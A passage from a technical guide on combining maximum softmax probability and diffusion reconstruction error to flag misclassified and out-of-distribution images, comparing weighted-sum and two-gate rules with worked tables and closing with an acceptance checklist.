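| All three | 0.881 | 34 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Adding the distance lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881 and quadrupled the mistakes among the most trusted half of the images. With 250 labelled images, no threshold on the three-signal score could be certified, because its ranking put more mistakes among the accepted images and, with so few labels, the upper limit on the error rate stayed above 5%.

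Gogulapati suggests an explanation but does not test it. Most correct predictions have an MSP very close to 1, so tiny differences in confidence separate them from the few confident mistakes. Random variation in the distance can easily reorder these predictions. The regression fits error probabilities rather than the ranking, so it may give the distance too much weight. The optimal-weight formula in the previous section can give an unhelpful signal no weight.

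This evidence is only suggestive for reconstruction error, because the distance comes from the classifier's own features, while reconstruction error comes from a separate model and might overlap less with MSP. Reconstruction error might also rank mistakes with an AUROC much lower than 0.822. The study used one training run and a simple distance, and it included no OOD inputs, so a signal that mainly detects those could only do harm. Still, the result shows that adding a second signal with a respectable AUROC can make a good one worse.

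### A weighted sum or two gates

A user can combine reconstruction error and MSP in a weighted sum with one threshold, or give each its own threshold and reject an input that fails either. With separate thresholds, the one on reconstruction error is for unfamiliar inputs and the one on MSP is for low confidence.

Signals must be on a common scale before they are combined in a weighted sum. DDPM-OOD, for example, converts its distances to z-scores. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) converts each score to a p-value, then to the corresponding standard normal quantile.

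Suppose both signals are on this scale, higher values mean more doubt, and the signals are independent on ID inputs. For a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the limit is 2.33 for the plain sum or 1.96 for each of two gates. The methods disagree about all three of these images:

| Reconstruction error | Classifier uncertainty | Sum | Decision by sum | Decision by two gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | accept | reject |
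| 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | reject | accept |
| −2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | accept | reject |

The sum rejects the second image because its moderately high reconstruction error and moderately low confidence add up. But it accepts the third, which could be a plain OOD image that is easy to denoise, because the very low reconstruction error offsets the low classifier confidence. With two gates, such an image still passes the reconstruction gate, but the confidence gate can reject it.

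The detector in *CORE* (2026) adds a standardised confidence score to a feature-based one. The paper says that the sum flags an input if either score is abnormal, but the first and third images show that this is only roughly true.

The best possible rule is nevertheless a weighted sum, according to Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. They derive it for a user who wants to reject both mistakes and OOD inputs:

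reject if a × (1 − p) + b × r > c

Here p is the true probability of the most likely class, and r is the density of the input among OOD data divided by its density among ID data. The constants a, b and c depend on the penalty for each type of error, the share of inputs the user can reject, and the expected share of OOD inputs.

With a = 0.8, b = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the rule rejects a completely familiar input (r = 0) if p is below 0.875. At r = 0.5, the cutoff rises to about 0.94, and above r = 1 the rule rejects the input regardless of confidence. Because r is never negative, a low r cannot offset low confidence, as it could in a sum of standardised scores.

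The user doesn't know r, but a reversed reconstruction error would be lowest where r is highest. Narasimhan and colleagues used substitutes for r such as the size of the PCA residual, which is a reconstruction error in feature space. Their tests used equal numbers of ID and OOD images and penalized an accepted OOD image three times as heavily as a mistake. On ImageNet, the residual version had a lower overall penalty than MSP on five OOD datasets and a higher one on three.

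Reehorst and Schniter offer a compromise that ignores reassuring values. Its simplest form adds the squares of the values above zero. The three images in the table get 6.25, 5.78 and 6.25, so this rule rejects them all at a 5% false-alarm rate, where the limit is about 4.23. In their tests, which used scores from another kind of network, a refined version beat several standard ways of combining p-values.

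In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested two gates, using MSP for confidence and various classifier-based scores for unfamiliarity. On their main measures, two gates can't score worse than one, because the pair of thresholds is chosen to give the best result on the test data and one gate can always be left open. Even so, the second gate brought almost no gain on near-OOD images.

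In a more realistic test, they chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and then applied them to handwritten digits, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set both times. The F1 score rewards accepting right answers while rejecting everything else:

| Gates | F1, thresholds carried over | F1, best thresholds for the test data |
|---|---|---|
| MSP only | 0.244 | 0.272 |
| OOD score only | 0.249 | 0.303 |
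| Both | 0.260 | 0.319 |

The second gate improved performance slightly, but changing the OOD data reduced the two-gate system's performance by much more. Li, Sha and colleagues describe threshold selection as underexplored.

A second gate also uses up part of the false-alarm budget. The table returns to the invented example and assumes bell curves and independent signals, with a false-alarm rate of about 5% on right answers:

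| Rule | Mistakes caught | OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| MSP gate alone | 63% | 51% |
| Two gates, 2.5% each | 53% | 78% |

Using both gates catches more failures in total than MSP alone once there are more than about 17 OOD inputs alongside the 45 mistakes. Replacing MSP with reconstruction error does so only above 238 OOD inputs. A good OOD signal is therefore much easier to justify as an addition to MSP than as a replacement.

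For reconstruction error, starting with two gates is safer because they limit the damage from a reversal. The user can also see why an input failed. Low confidence may call for an expert's opinion, while an unfamiliar input may call for a camera check. The user can apply the MSP gate first and run the slower diffusion model only on the inputs that pass.

### An acceptance checklist

1. Write down which failures the detector must catch, and estimate how common mistakes and OOD inputs will be.
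2. Run the reversal checks on smooth images, file size and both tails of the scores.
3. Test whether reconstruction error improves on MSP for the classifier's own mistakes. If it doesn't, use it only for OOD detection.
4. Set the threshold on at least 1,000 ID images from the intended source, after removing any OOD images.
5. Measure the share of OOD inputs caught on several datasets, including near-OOD ones, without changing the threshold. Plan for the worst relevant result.
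6. Calculate the expected number of alarms and the share that will be right. Check that someone has time to review them.
7. Compare MSP alone, reconstruction error alone and two gates at the same false-alarm rate, over every plausible mix of failures and groups.
8. Repeat the threshold and the tests after any change to the camera, image processing, noise levels, diffusion model or classifier.
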